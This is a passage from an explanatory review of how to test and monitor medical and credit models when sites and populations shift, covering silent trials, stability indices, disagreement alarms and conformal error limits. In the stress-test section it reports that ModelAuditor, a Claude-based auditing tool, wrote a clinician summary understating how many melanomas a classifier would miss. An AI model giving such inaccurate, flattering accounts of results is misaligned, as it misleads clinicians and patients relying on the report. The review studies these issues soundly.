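The method also helped describe when the model would do badly. In the samples where the model did worst, being tested was less closely related to having sepsis. The model would therefore do worst at hospitals where doctors test widely instead of selectively, although doubling the testing rate lowered its accuracy only slightly. A second model, which the researchers had trained to withstand changes in testing, lost less accuracy.

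All of this assumes that the records contain the facts doctors use when they order tests. If doctors also go by how ill someone looks, the patients they tested may not represent those they would test under a broader policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues also point out that we can't use emergency department records to evaluate how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

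Li and colleagues argue that the method doesn't properly correct for errors in the cut-off between selected and unselected patients. This should have little practical effect in large samples, because a slightly wrong cut-off only swaps patients for whom the model is wrong almost equally often.

### Unlabelled patients and missing outcomes

If the new hospital can share its patients' records, an evaluator no longer has to guess how the mix of patients will differ. But the outcomes from the old hospital may be incomplete, because doctors learn a test result only if they order the test. The estimator by Ulichney and Coston, introduced earlier, corrects for both problems at once:

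deployment error = E_source[(q(x)/p(x)) × (D/π(x)) × loss].

As before, q(x)/p(x) is how much more common a patient with inputs x is at the new hospital. D is 1 if the patient's outcome is known and 0 if not, and π(x) is the probability that it is known.

Suppose 20% of patients at the old hospital are elderly, compared with 50% at the new one. The old hospital has outcome data for half of its young patients but only a quarter of its elderly ones. The model is wrong about 4% of young patients and 20% of elderly ones, so its true error rate at the new hospital will be 12%.

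| Correction | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Missing outcomes only | 7.2% |
| Different patients only | 9.3% |
| Both | 12.0% |

To get the right answer, the evaluator gives each old patient with a known outcome a weight of 2.5 × 4 = 10 and each young one a weight of 0.625 × 2 = 1.25. Out of 1,000 patients at the old hospital, the 50 old patients with known outcomes carry half the total weight, so a few unusual cases could distort the estimate. Ulichney and Coston therefore predict the model's loss for every patient at the new hospital and use the weighted cases only to correct those predictions. The remaining bias is roughly the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the predictions, so it is small if either is accurate.

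The estimator needs four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded facts, whether the outcome is known has nothing to do with what it is.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes is the same at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the old hospital has some chance of a known outcome.
- There is a limit on how much more common any kind of patient is at the new hospital.

The main experiment used real intensive-care patients from several US hospitals but simulated their outcomes, so that the true error was known. The model came from one hospital, and the researchers estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. Their estimator had the least bias at all three. Its advantage was less clear in typical total error, which also includes random variation. At one hospital, a method that corrected only for the different mix of patients did about as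 well, and at another, a method that corrected only for missing outcomes did about as well. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

Ulichney and Coston also used real laboratory results, such as signs of heart damage, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For some results and hospitals, the corrected estimates of the model's error were much higher than the uncorrected ones. Since the missing results are unknown, this shows that the correction can change the estimates substantially, but not that the corrected estimates are right.

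Finally, they broke each assumption in turn in simulated data. The estimator still worked fairly well when some kinds of patient rarely had known outcomes or were much more common at the new site. It became increasingly biased when an unrecorded fact affected both the outcome and whether it was known, or when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. The assumptions that rule out these last two problems can't be tested directly from the data. Approving loans at random, as Monedo did, avoids the first of the two, because chance decides which outcomes the lender sees.

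### Stress-test suites and automated auditors

A developer with no data from the new site can still simulate changes that are likely to occur there. Choosing these changes takes expertise, and some recent tools try to automate the choice. Kuhn and Buettner carried out the melanoma audit described earlier with ModelAuditor, a program built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A user supplies a trained image model and some sample images, then answers questions about where the image model will be used. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 simulated changes to apply, such as blur, rotation and altered staining. The program then runs the tests and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 US cents.

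For the melanoma classifier, the user said that rural clinics would take the photographs with smartphones. ModelAuditor predicted trouble with lighting and with lesions that were small or off-centre. When the researchers tested the classifier on photographs from other hospitals, which had both problems, its performance fell. But in the program's summary for clinicians, the classifier was expected to miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. By the audit's own figures it would miss more than half, and it missed 41% even before the lighting changed. A person should therefore check the numbers behind such a report.

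The audit results also suggested retraining the models with altered images added to the training data. Across tests on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance that the models had lost on data from elsewhere. At least three quarters of the loss therefore remained, although Kuhn and Buettner say at one point that retraining recovered most of it. A standard set of image alterations, chosen without regard to the task, recovered less. On skin images from an Australian clinic, models trained with the standard set did worse than models trained with no alterations.

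Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose a fixed set of tests with numerical limits for models that use tables of data. Three of the main tests are:

- small changes to the inputs, such as measurement noise, should alter fewer than 5% of decisions;
- the AUROC should differ by no more than 0.05 between the best-served and worst-served demographic groups;
- moving the decision threshold from 50% to any value between 10% and 90% should alter no more than 10% of decisions.

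A model passes a test only if the whole 95% interval is within the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is beyond it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs to collect more cases. The table shows results for four of the seven datasets in the study.

| Predicted outcome and data | AUROC | Decisions altered by input changes | AUROC gap between groups | Decisions altered by moving the threshold |
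|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission of diabetic patients, US hospitals | 0.636 | 0.04% (pass) | 0.262 (fail) | 49.1% (fail) |
| Heart disease, 2024 national survey | 0.836 | 1.1% (pass) | 0.328 (fail) | 22.5% (fail) |
| Diabetes, 2023 national survey | 0.839 | 1.7% (pass) | 0.183 (fail) | 32.5% (fail) |
| Diabetes, 2021–2023 health examinations | 0.964 | 2.7% (pass) | 0.075 (inconclusive) | 9.8% (inconclusive) |

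The gaps between groups are the most informative result. Part of the 0.328 gap comes from two racial groups with only about 14 and 26 people in the test. Without them, the gap is 0.221, still more than four times the limit.

The failures in the last column are less worrying than they look. About 11% of respondents to the 2023 survey had diabetes, so even a well-calibrated model would estimate a risk near 10% for many respondents. Moving the threshold from 50% to 10% will inevitably reclassify many people, and few clinics would make such a large change without expecting that.

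The passes in the third column are also weak evidence. If few people have a predicted risk near 50%, small changes to the inputs can't alter many decisions. The result also depends on the kind of change. On an artificial dataset, rescaling patients' ages altered as few as 2.5% of decisions, while the stronger of two levels of random noise altered 10.1%. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of changes would give a different score. Because they took each model's training and test cases from the same dataset, the results don't measure performance at a new site, though they do reveal weaknesses that an average hides.

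### Changes nobody thought of

The main objection to these methods is that they cover only changes that someone thought of or that the data already contain. The worst-case subpopulation measure doesn't require anyone to name the groups, but it can find only groups that the recorded variables distinguish. Testing a model with simulated changes in brightness doesn't show how it will perform on images from a new kind of scanner. The objection would matter less if models that passed one stress test usually passed others.

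CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a study in which Stanford researchers evaluated more than 500 image models for recognising animals, cancerous tissue and land use. They measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, the ability to flag very different inputs, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and resistance to deliberate tampering. Almost every change to the training method improved only one of these five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs.

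One important exception was starting from a model already trained on a large, general collection of images. This improved reliability on several measures at once but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Models trained on images paired with text did best. Broad training may therefore protect a model against some changes that nobody tested, but the study can't show which ones.

Developers often don't test for even the changes they could easily foresee. In the survey of biomedical models by Xian and colleagues, described earlier, only about three of the just over 50 models (5.9%) had a test on deliberately shifted data, and about two (3.9%) had one on synthetic data. Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, but a hospital can't rely on those.

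Xian and colleagues recommend that developers write a specification for each task, listing the conditions under which they have tested the model. In one of their two invented examples, a pharmacy chatbot has been tested on conversations of up to 12 turns, with typing errors, missing patient information and questions about drugs that don't exist. In the other, an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans has been tested on scanners from the four leading manufacturers and on common image faults. A hospital that used another manufacturer's scanner would know that it needed to run its own test.

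A list of conditions also needs the number of cases tested and the required success rate, which neither example gives. By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 100 conversations containing typing errors could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

### Choosing external sites

Testing at other hospitals can reveal problems that nobody predicted, because real sites differ in many ways at once. The number of sites matters more than the number of patients at each. If a model works well at five hospitals chosen at random, it could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals. This follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, since a model with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance, (1 − 0.45)⁵, of working well at all five. If it works well at 20 hospitals, the limit falls to 14%.

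Most developers cannot test at 20 hospitals, but they can choose a few that differ as much as possible in patients, equipment and routines. Results can vary between hospitals. In the WILDS tumour data, for example, accuracy fell much more at one unseen hospital than at the other. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that testing on several datasets supports only limited conclusions if the datasets are too similar or if nobody can say how they differ.

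A model that performs poorly at a new site may still be usable after refitting. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Kovacheva and colleagues on a model that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth. Its AUROC was 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, but refitting it on local data raised this to 0.75. A hospital that refits a model needs to test it on other local patients, because testing it on the patients used for refitting would not give a fair estimate of its performance.

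### Silent trials

The most direct test before deployment is to run the finished model on current patients while hiding its output from the staff who treat them, as the Massachusetts sepsis studies described earlier did. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for such trials in pathology, explains that they also show whether the data a model needs are available in practice and whether its answers arrive in time to be useful. Tests on archived records can miss both kinds of problem, because the records may include results that reached the ward hours after a decision.

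In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020, they ran it on 523 kidney examinations from 150 new patients at a children's hospital in Toronto, without using its predictions in the patients' care. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

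The team found three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the new images were PNG files, while the originals were JPEGs. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to between 0.84 and 0.85.

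The team had used the first silent trial to find the fault, so it needed new patients to test the repair. It retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92. The model detected at least 97% of the blocked kidneys but correctly ruled out a blockage in only about half of the others. The second trial took place at the same hospital and included only 28 patients with a blockage, so it supports using the model there more than elsewhere.

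A file format problem is easy to correct, but it is also easy to overlook because doctors reading the scans would have had no reason to notice it, and a test on archived JPEGs could not have revealed it. If the hospital had deployed the model without a silent trial, doctors would have received a warning about every infant.

Silent trials are still fairly uncommon. *STEP* reports that a recent review found 75 of them in 16 countries. That review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, says the silent phase has received less attention than model development or formal clinical testing. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the reviewers found no clear guidelines and large differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also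 describes the method as useful but not yet standardised. When a model is reported to have passed a silent trial, a hospital therefore needs to ask how long the trial ran, which patients it covered and what counted as success.

The number of patients with the disease limits how precisely a silent trial can measure the share of cases the model catches. By Hoeffding's inequality, a trial with 1,000 independent patients can estimate overall accuracy to within 4.3 points. If 2% of them have the disease, the estimate of the share caught is based on only 20 patients, and the margin grows to 30 points. A hospital can narrow it by running the trial for longer, or by pooling results with similar hospitals if the model performs similarly at each.

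A silent trial keeps patients safe by hiding the model's output from doctors, so it can't show whether doctors would trust the model too much, ignore it or act on it in time. Kwong and colleagues treat the silent trial as the second of three stages, followed by a clinical trial in which the model's predictions affect care.

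## Monitoring and abstention after deployment

A model that passes every test before deployment can still fail later, when patients, borrowers or equipment change. The surest way to notice is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, but those can take a long time to learn. A hospital knows after 30 days whether a patient has come back, while a lender may wait three years to find out whether a borrower repaid.

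Until outcomes are known, evaluators can watch the model's inputs, such as patients' ages or the share of missing blood tests, and its outputs, such as how many patients trigger an alert. In spring 2020 the jump in sepsis alerts at Michigan was obvious within weeks, although nobody yet knew how many of the alerts were right. Lenders can also watch for early signs of default, such as a missed first payment, but some borrowers who miss it go on to repay.

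### The population stability index

Lenders often summarise a change in a model's scores with the population stability index. They sort applicants into bands by score and compare the share in each band now (a) with the share they expected from the data used to build the model (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e).

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.054 |
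| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |

The index totals about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, and a value above 0.25 means a large one. The index would be the same if the shares had moved the other way, from 35% to 50% low-risk and from 35% to 20% high-risk, so it does not show whether applicants have become riskier or safer.

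The index can reach 0.14 while the model remains accurate. Suppose 3% of low-risk, 8% of medium-risk and 20% of high-risk applicants default, as the model predicts, and these rates stay the same while the share of riskier applicants grows. The overall default rate rises from 7.9% to 10.5%, and the model predicts the rise correctly. The lender may want to lend less, but it has no reason to replace the model.

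The index can also rise by chance, especially when there are few applicants, and a fixed cut-off does not account for this. With ten equal bands and 100 applicants a month, random variation alone produces an average index of about 0.09 and pushes the index above 0.1 in about a third of months. With 10,000 applicants, the average is 0.0009.

More seriously, the index cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the default rate doubles in every band but the same kinds of people apply, the index is zero and the model predicts half the true rate. No calculation based only on inputs and scores can detect such a change, for the same reason that no method could tell world A from world B in the example of the ring on the scans. Lenders discover these errors from repayment records, as with the LendingClub models that underestimated defaults in 2016.

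The policy that Rahman and Tabassum tested, which updates a credit model only when needed, has a similar weakness. If the inputs have hardly changed, it leaves the model as it is, however large the model's error. If defaults doubled among familiar types of applicants, the policy would not trigger an update, even after the lender had seen the defaults.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods, such as the confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues described earlier, also estimate a model's accuracy on new cases before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose a model got 100 of 1,000 past cases wrong, and its confidence was below 72% in exactly 100 of the 1,000. If its confidence is below 72% in 180 of this month's 1,000 cases, the method estimates that its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 82%.

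The other method described earlier estimates accuracy from agreement between models. Suppose pairs of models agreed on 90% of past cases but agree on only 80% of new ones. On the probit scale, agreement has fallen from 1.28 to 0.84. If accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale, a model that was 95% accurate is now about 89% accurate. In practice, evaluators need many pairs of models to fit the line, because its slope may not be 1.

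Both estimates can be far off when a model is confidently wrong or when all the models rely on the same shortcut. A hospital could reasonably use them to decide which month's cases to check first, but not to justify skipping the checks.

A more cautious approach is to search for a second model that matches the deployed one on old data but differs from it as much as possible on new data. This difference gives an upper estimate of how much worse the deployed model may have become. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) object in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that such estimates rest on the assumption that performance has fallen, so they tend to produce false alarms after harmless changes.

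### An alarm based on disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm of their own, called D3M, that is meant to stay silent after harmless changes. It relies on the fact that many models can fit the same data. If all of them still agree on the new cases, the change probably doesn't matter. If they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. The method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over many possible layers, not a single set of numbers. The average prediction serves as the deployed model.
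2. Draw a small batch of held-out familiar cases. Sample many alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat with many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
3. After deployment, compute the same figure for a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the figures from familiar batches.

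The hospital does not need outcomes for the new cases, and it does not have to keep the original training data, which may contain private records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models were known to perform worse on the new cases. The table shows the share of trials in which each method raised an alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and must retrain a model for each check. The last column is for a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones.

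| Data | New cases per batch | D3M | Detectron | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% | 51% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Everyday photographs, rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| | 20 | 45% | 54% | 4% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tumour patches, another hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% | 59% |
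| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

The photographs are the best argument for disagreement methods. Models are less accurate on the new pictures, but these look so much like the old ones that the classifier almost never detected a change. On the heart data with 50 patients, the simple classifier did best, and D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points over ten training runs. A hospital that installed one copy of D3M could therefore get an alarm much better or worse than average.

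The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods afterwards. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Performance dropped clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the drop, so this second test is little help in choosing between them.

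Repeated checks can produce many false alarms even when the false-alarm rate per check is low. With a 5% rate, a hospital that checks one model every week can expect two or three false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 93% if the checks are independent. Checking larger batches of cases makes a real failure easier to detect but delays the warning.

Nguyen and colleagues identify several conditions in which D3M fails. D3M assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it would miss a new definition of default. If the deployed model is poor to begin with, the models D3M compares it with may already disagree with it so much on familiar cases that a harmful change adds no noticeable disagreement. The alarm is then no more likely to sound after a real failure than by chance, however many cases arrive. And if the class of models is very flexible, some of them will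 disagree with the deployed model after almost any change.

Another problem is that the theory's condition for disagreement to prove that performance has fallen cannot be met once the inputs have changed. The condition requires the rate of disagreement between two models to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new inputs, plus an allowance for the model's original error. That distance is the largest change in how often any set of inputs occurs. The inputs on which the two models disagree are one such set, so the rate of disagreement cannot rise by more than the distance itself.

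Such a proof would need further assumptions, because the alarm is equally likely to go off whether the ring in the earlier example is harmless or a sign of disease. An alarm from D3M is therefore best understood as a warning that the old data are not enough to show how well the model is doing. The hospital still has to look up some diagnoses to find out.

### Thresholds that limit the error rate

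A system can also abstain on individual uncertain cases, passing them to a person instead of answering. The simplest method is to abstain when the model's stated confidence falls below a set minimum, but that confidence may not match the model's accuracy. Conformal prediction instead uses a threshold based on past errors.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses. It gives each one a strangeness score, equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right diagnosis, and uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a score no higher than the threshold. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place when all 100 scores are ranked. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the list omits the true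 diagnosis at most 10% of the time. In general, with n past cases and an error limit α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The argument works for any model, but a bad model produces longer lists. The system can then answer when the list contains exactly one diagnosis and refer the patient to a doctor otherwise. But the 10% limit applies to all patients together, so the error rate can be higher among those the system answers for. If it answers for half of the patients and all the errors fall in that half, 20% of its answers can be wrong.

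The limit depends on the new patient being interchangeable with the old ones. At a hospital where 30% of true diagnoses have scores above the threshold, the lists omit the right diagnosis 30% of the time. If the hospital knew that no kind of case, as defined by both its features and its diagnosis, was more than twice as common as before, it could still claim a limit of 20%, by the same reasoning that gives the bound of B times the test error. But it could not learn this from the unlabelled cases.

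### CARE and medical summaries

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to limit errors in language-model summaries of medical documents. These summaries can leave out important facts or include claims that the source doesn't support. A second language model scores each sentence, and CARE highlights the doubtful ones for a clinician to check.

For unsupported claims, the quantity to limit is the share of documents with at least one such claim that CARE fails to highlight. Let R be this share among n past documents at a given threshold. Bedi and colleagues choose the threshold that highlights the fewest sentences while satisfying

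(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 350 past documents and a limit of 15%, CARE may miss a claim in at most 51 of them.

CARE uses two thresholds for omissions because it has to find sentences in the source that are both important and missing from the summary. Here the limit applies to the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to highlight. The researchers start with the most cautious pairs of thresholds and move towards stricter ones, stopping when they can no longer show with 95% confidence that the average is within the limit. This procedure requires at least 19 past documents, since 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%.

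When the threshold was set for importance alone and an untested filter for missing content was then added, CARE failed to highlight 19% to 50% of omissions on average, depending on the dataset. A hospital could make the same mistake by adding its own filter to reduce the number of highlighted sentences.

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five collections of documents, repeatedly dividing each at random into past and new documents. With a limit of 15%, unsupported claims averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%, and omissions between 2.0% and 10.4%. They then applied each collection's omission thresholds to the other four, where the guarantee no longer holds. Average omissions stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers. The exception, from a private set of discharge summaries to a public set of hospital records, reached 15.5%.

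This is encouraging, but the thresholds were cautious enough to keep the average miss rate at or below about 10% on the collections they were set on, so it could rise considerably without crossing the limit. With thresholds set on chest X-ray reports, CARE missed 10.4% of omissions in doctor–patient conversations, twice as many as with thresholds set on the conversations themselves. Four of the 19 successes were transfers to the short X-ray reports, where CARE missed less than 1% whichever thresholds it used. A lender or hospital whose thresholds left a smaller margin could not expect the same result.

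The transfers also covered only omissions. In another test, the researchers set the threshold for unsupported claims on the shorter discharge summaries and applied it to the longer ones. CARE then missed an unsupported claim in 17.5% of documents, compared with 12.7% when short and long documents were mixed. Longer documents offer more chances for error, so even a change in length within one hospital's records can push the miss rate above the limit.

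### The cost in cases for people to check

An error limit is useful only if people can handle the cases that the system passes to them. The table shows how much a clinician has to check with CARE at the 15% limit. The last column shows an alternative that controls the same risk of unsupported claims by rejecting whole summaries whose sentences have low average support.

| Documents | Summary sentences to check for unsupported claims | Source sentences to check for omissions | Whole summaries rejected by the alternative |
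|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 14% | 29% | 59% |
| Hospital records | 14% | 62% | 57% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| Discharge summaries | 23% | 66% | 79% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 72% | 28% |

Highlighting sentences is better than discarding most of the summaries. But a clinician would have to check 236 source sentences for a typical discharge summary, which removes much of the benefit of a summary. Even then, CARE misses at least one omission in most of the long documents, because it limits only the average share of omissions missed.

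Passing a problem to a person also doesn't guarantee that the person will correct it. In a small trial, three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 75 summaries with or without CARE. Together, the clinicians and CARE's highlights identified 79% of omissions, compared with 50% for clinicians alone, and the reviews took no longer. But clinicians corrected highlighted and unhighlighted false claims at similar rates, and their edits reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without CARE, as measured by an automated check.

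The guarantee is also only as reliable as its labels. GPT-5 labelled which omissions in the past documents were important. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the conversations, CARE missed 7% of the omissions that one considered important and 21% of those that the other did.

The number of cases the system hands over depends mainly on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and that ability can decline on unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes, which are small models that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is reliable. They measured how well each probe picked out the worst answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is as good as knowing the right answers.

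For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the best probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, but none trained only on other kinds of task scored above 0.35. The probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, a measure that needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. For long answers, the best probe scored 0.32 on familiar data, and none exceeded 0.12 on unfamiliar data. The decline was smaller when a language model judged which answers were correct, so part of it depends on the measure of correctness. Stacey and colleagues also found that choices with almost no effect on familiar data, such as which network layer a probe reads, made a large difference on unfamiliar data.

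Setting a new threshold on local data would restore the error limit, but it can't make a poor score informative. When Bedi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score the sentences, CARE stayed within its limit by highlighting every sentence in every summary.

### Testing again at each hospital

All these methods eventually require some confirmed outcomes from the place where the model is in use. In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in Nature Medicine that hospitals should replace one-off external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. The sepsis audits described earlier support testing at each hospital, because the same model performed very differently from one hospital to another, and the pandemic supports repeating the tests.

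One objection is that reviewing records takes too much of clinicians' time. Suppose a hospital has 30 models and a clinician needs ten minutes to review a patient's record. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen records per model would take 500 hours every quarter, and by Hoeffding's inequality, it would estimate each model's accuracy only to within 14 points with 95% confidence. The hospital can save time by concentrating reviews on the models that could do the most harm, or by using outcomes that it already records, such as readmissions. But recorded outcomes can mislead when a model influences treatment, because an alert that helps clinicians prevent the predicted event will look like a false alarm.

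Small samples are a harder problem. Suppose a model used to catch 80% of cases of a disease and now catches 60%. A hospital needs about 35 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. At ten cases a month, that takes three and a half months. A rural clinic with two cases a month would need almost a year and a half, by which time the model or the patients may have changed again. Hospitals can pool their results, but pooling hides the local differences that the tests are meant to find.

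These objections are a reason to keep external validation as well. A small clinic can learn from other hospitals' studies which models are worth trying, then check its own few cases for gross failures. Very few cases are enough to detect a failure as large as the kidney model flagging every infant.

### What regulators ask for

Mukundan and colleagues offer a useful test of the rules by distinguishing evidence that a system works where its developers studied it from evidence that it will work for an institution's own people, period and workflow. The developer can supply the first kind, but in their view the institution must justify the second. They argue that a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee when nobody can defend the assumptions that connect the benchmark to future use.

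In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for a stated intended use. A developer who wants to update a model later can include a plan for the changes in the original application, and can then make them without a new application. The FDA's guidance on such plans, finalised in December 2024, asks the developer to describe each planned change, the tests it must pass and its risks. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA also recommended plans for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale. Both documents are recommendations that connect the evidence to an intended use. However, a use such as "adults in hospital" covers thousands of sites, and neither document requires each hospital to test the device on its own patients.

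The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators on 17 April, replaces their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The agencies also withdrew 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is risk-based, so banks should put the most effort into the models that could cause the most damage. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* treats that figure as a cut-off, but the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution the agency supervises.

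According to KPMG (2026), examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, only when poor risk management contributes to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The guidance covers ordinary credit scorecards but not generative AI or AI agents, about which the agencies plan to ask for information. *Bank AI Audits* (Regulatory Council, 3 December 2026) still describes that exclusion as current and warns banks that other duties apply to these systems.

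In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, partly addressed the gap. Its framework helps examiners assess banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). The framework has sections on testing and performance monitoring, but Newsroom America reports that it does not create new expectations for banks.

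Unlike the American documents, the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties. For high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Article 10, which comes closest to the test that Mukundan and colleagues propose, requires developers to consider what their data measure and to take account of the system's intended geographical and practical setting. Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it and, where they control the input data, make sure that the data suit the system's purpose.

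The Act still lets the developer define the intended setting. A developer that names "European hospitals" and tests at five of them could report a good average even if the system fails at a sixth. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for the worst site and no schedule for local tests.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers therefore need to check the amended text for the current dates.

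The voluntary playbook of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, has the clearest wording on the setting in which a system is used. Mukundan and colleagues point out that it explicitly names external validity and recommends a response when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. They would require institutions, before relying on a system, to list the changes that call for a new test, such as a different patient population or model version, and to name someone with the authority to suspend it. The hospital committee that paused the sepsis alerts at Michigan already had that authority. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their proposal would improve decisions, and that a completed form proves nothing by itself.
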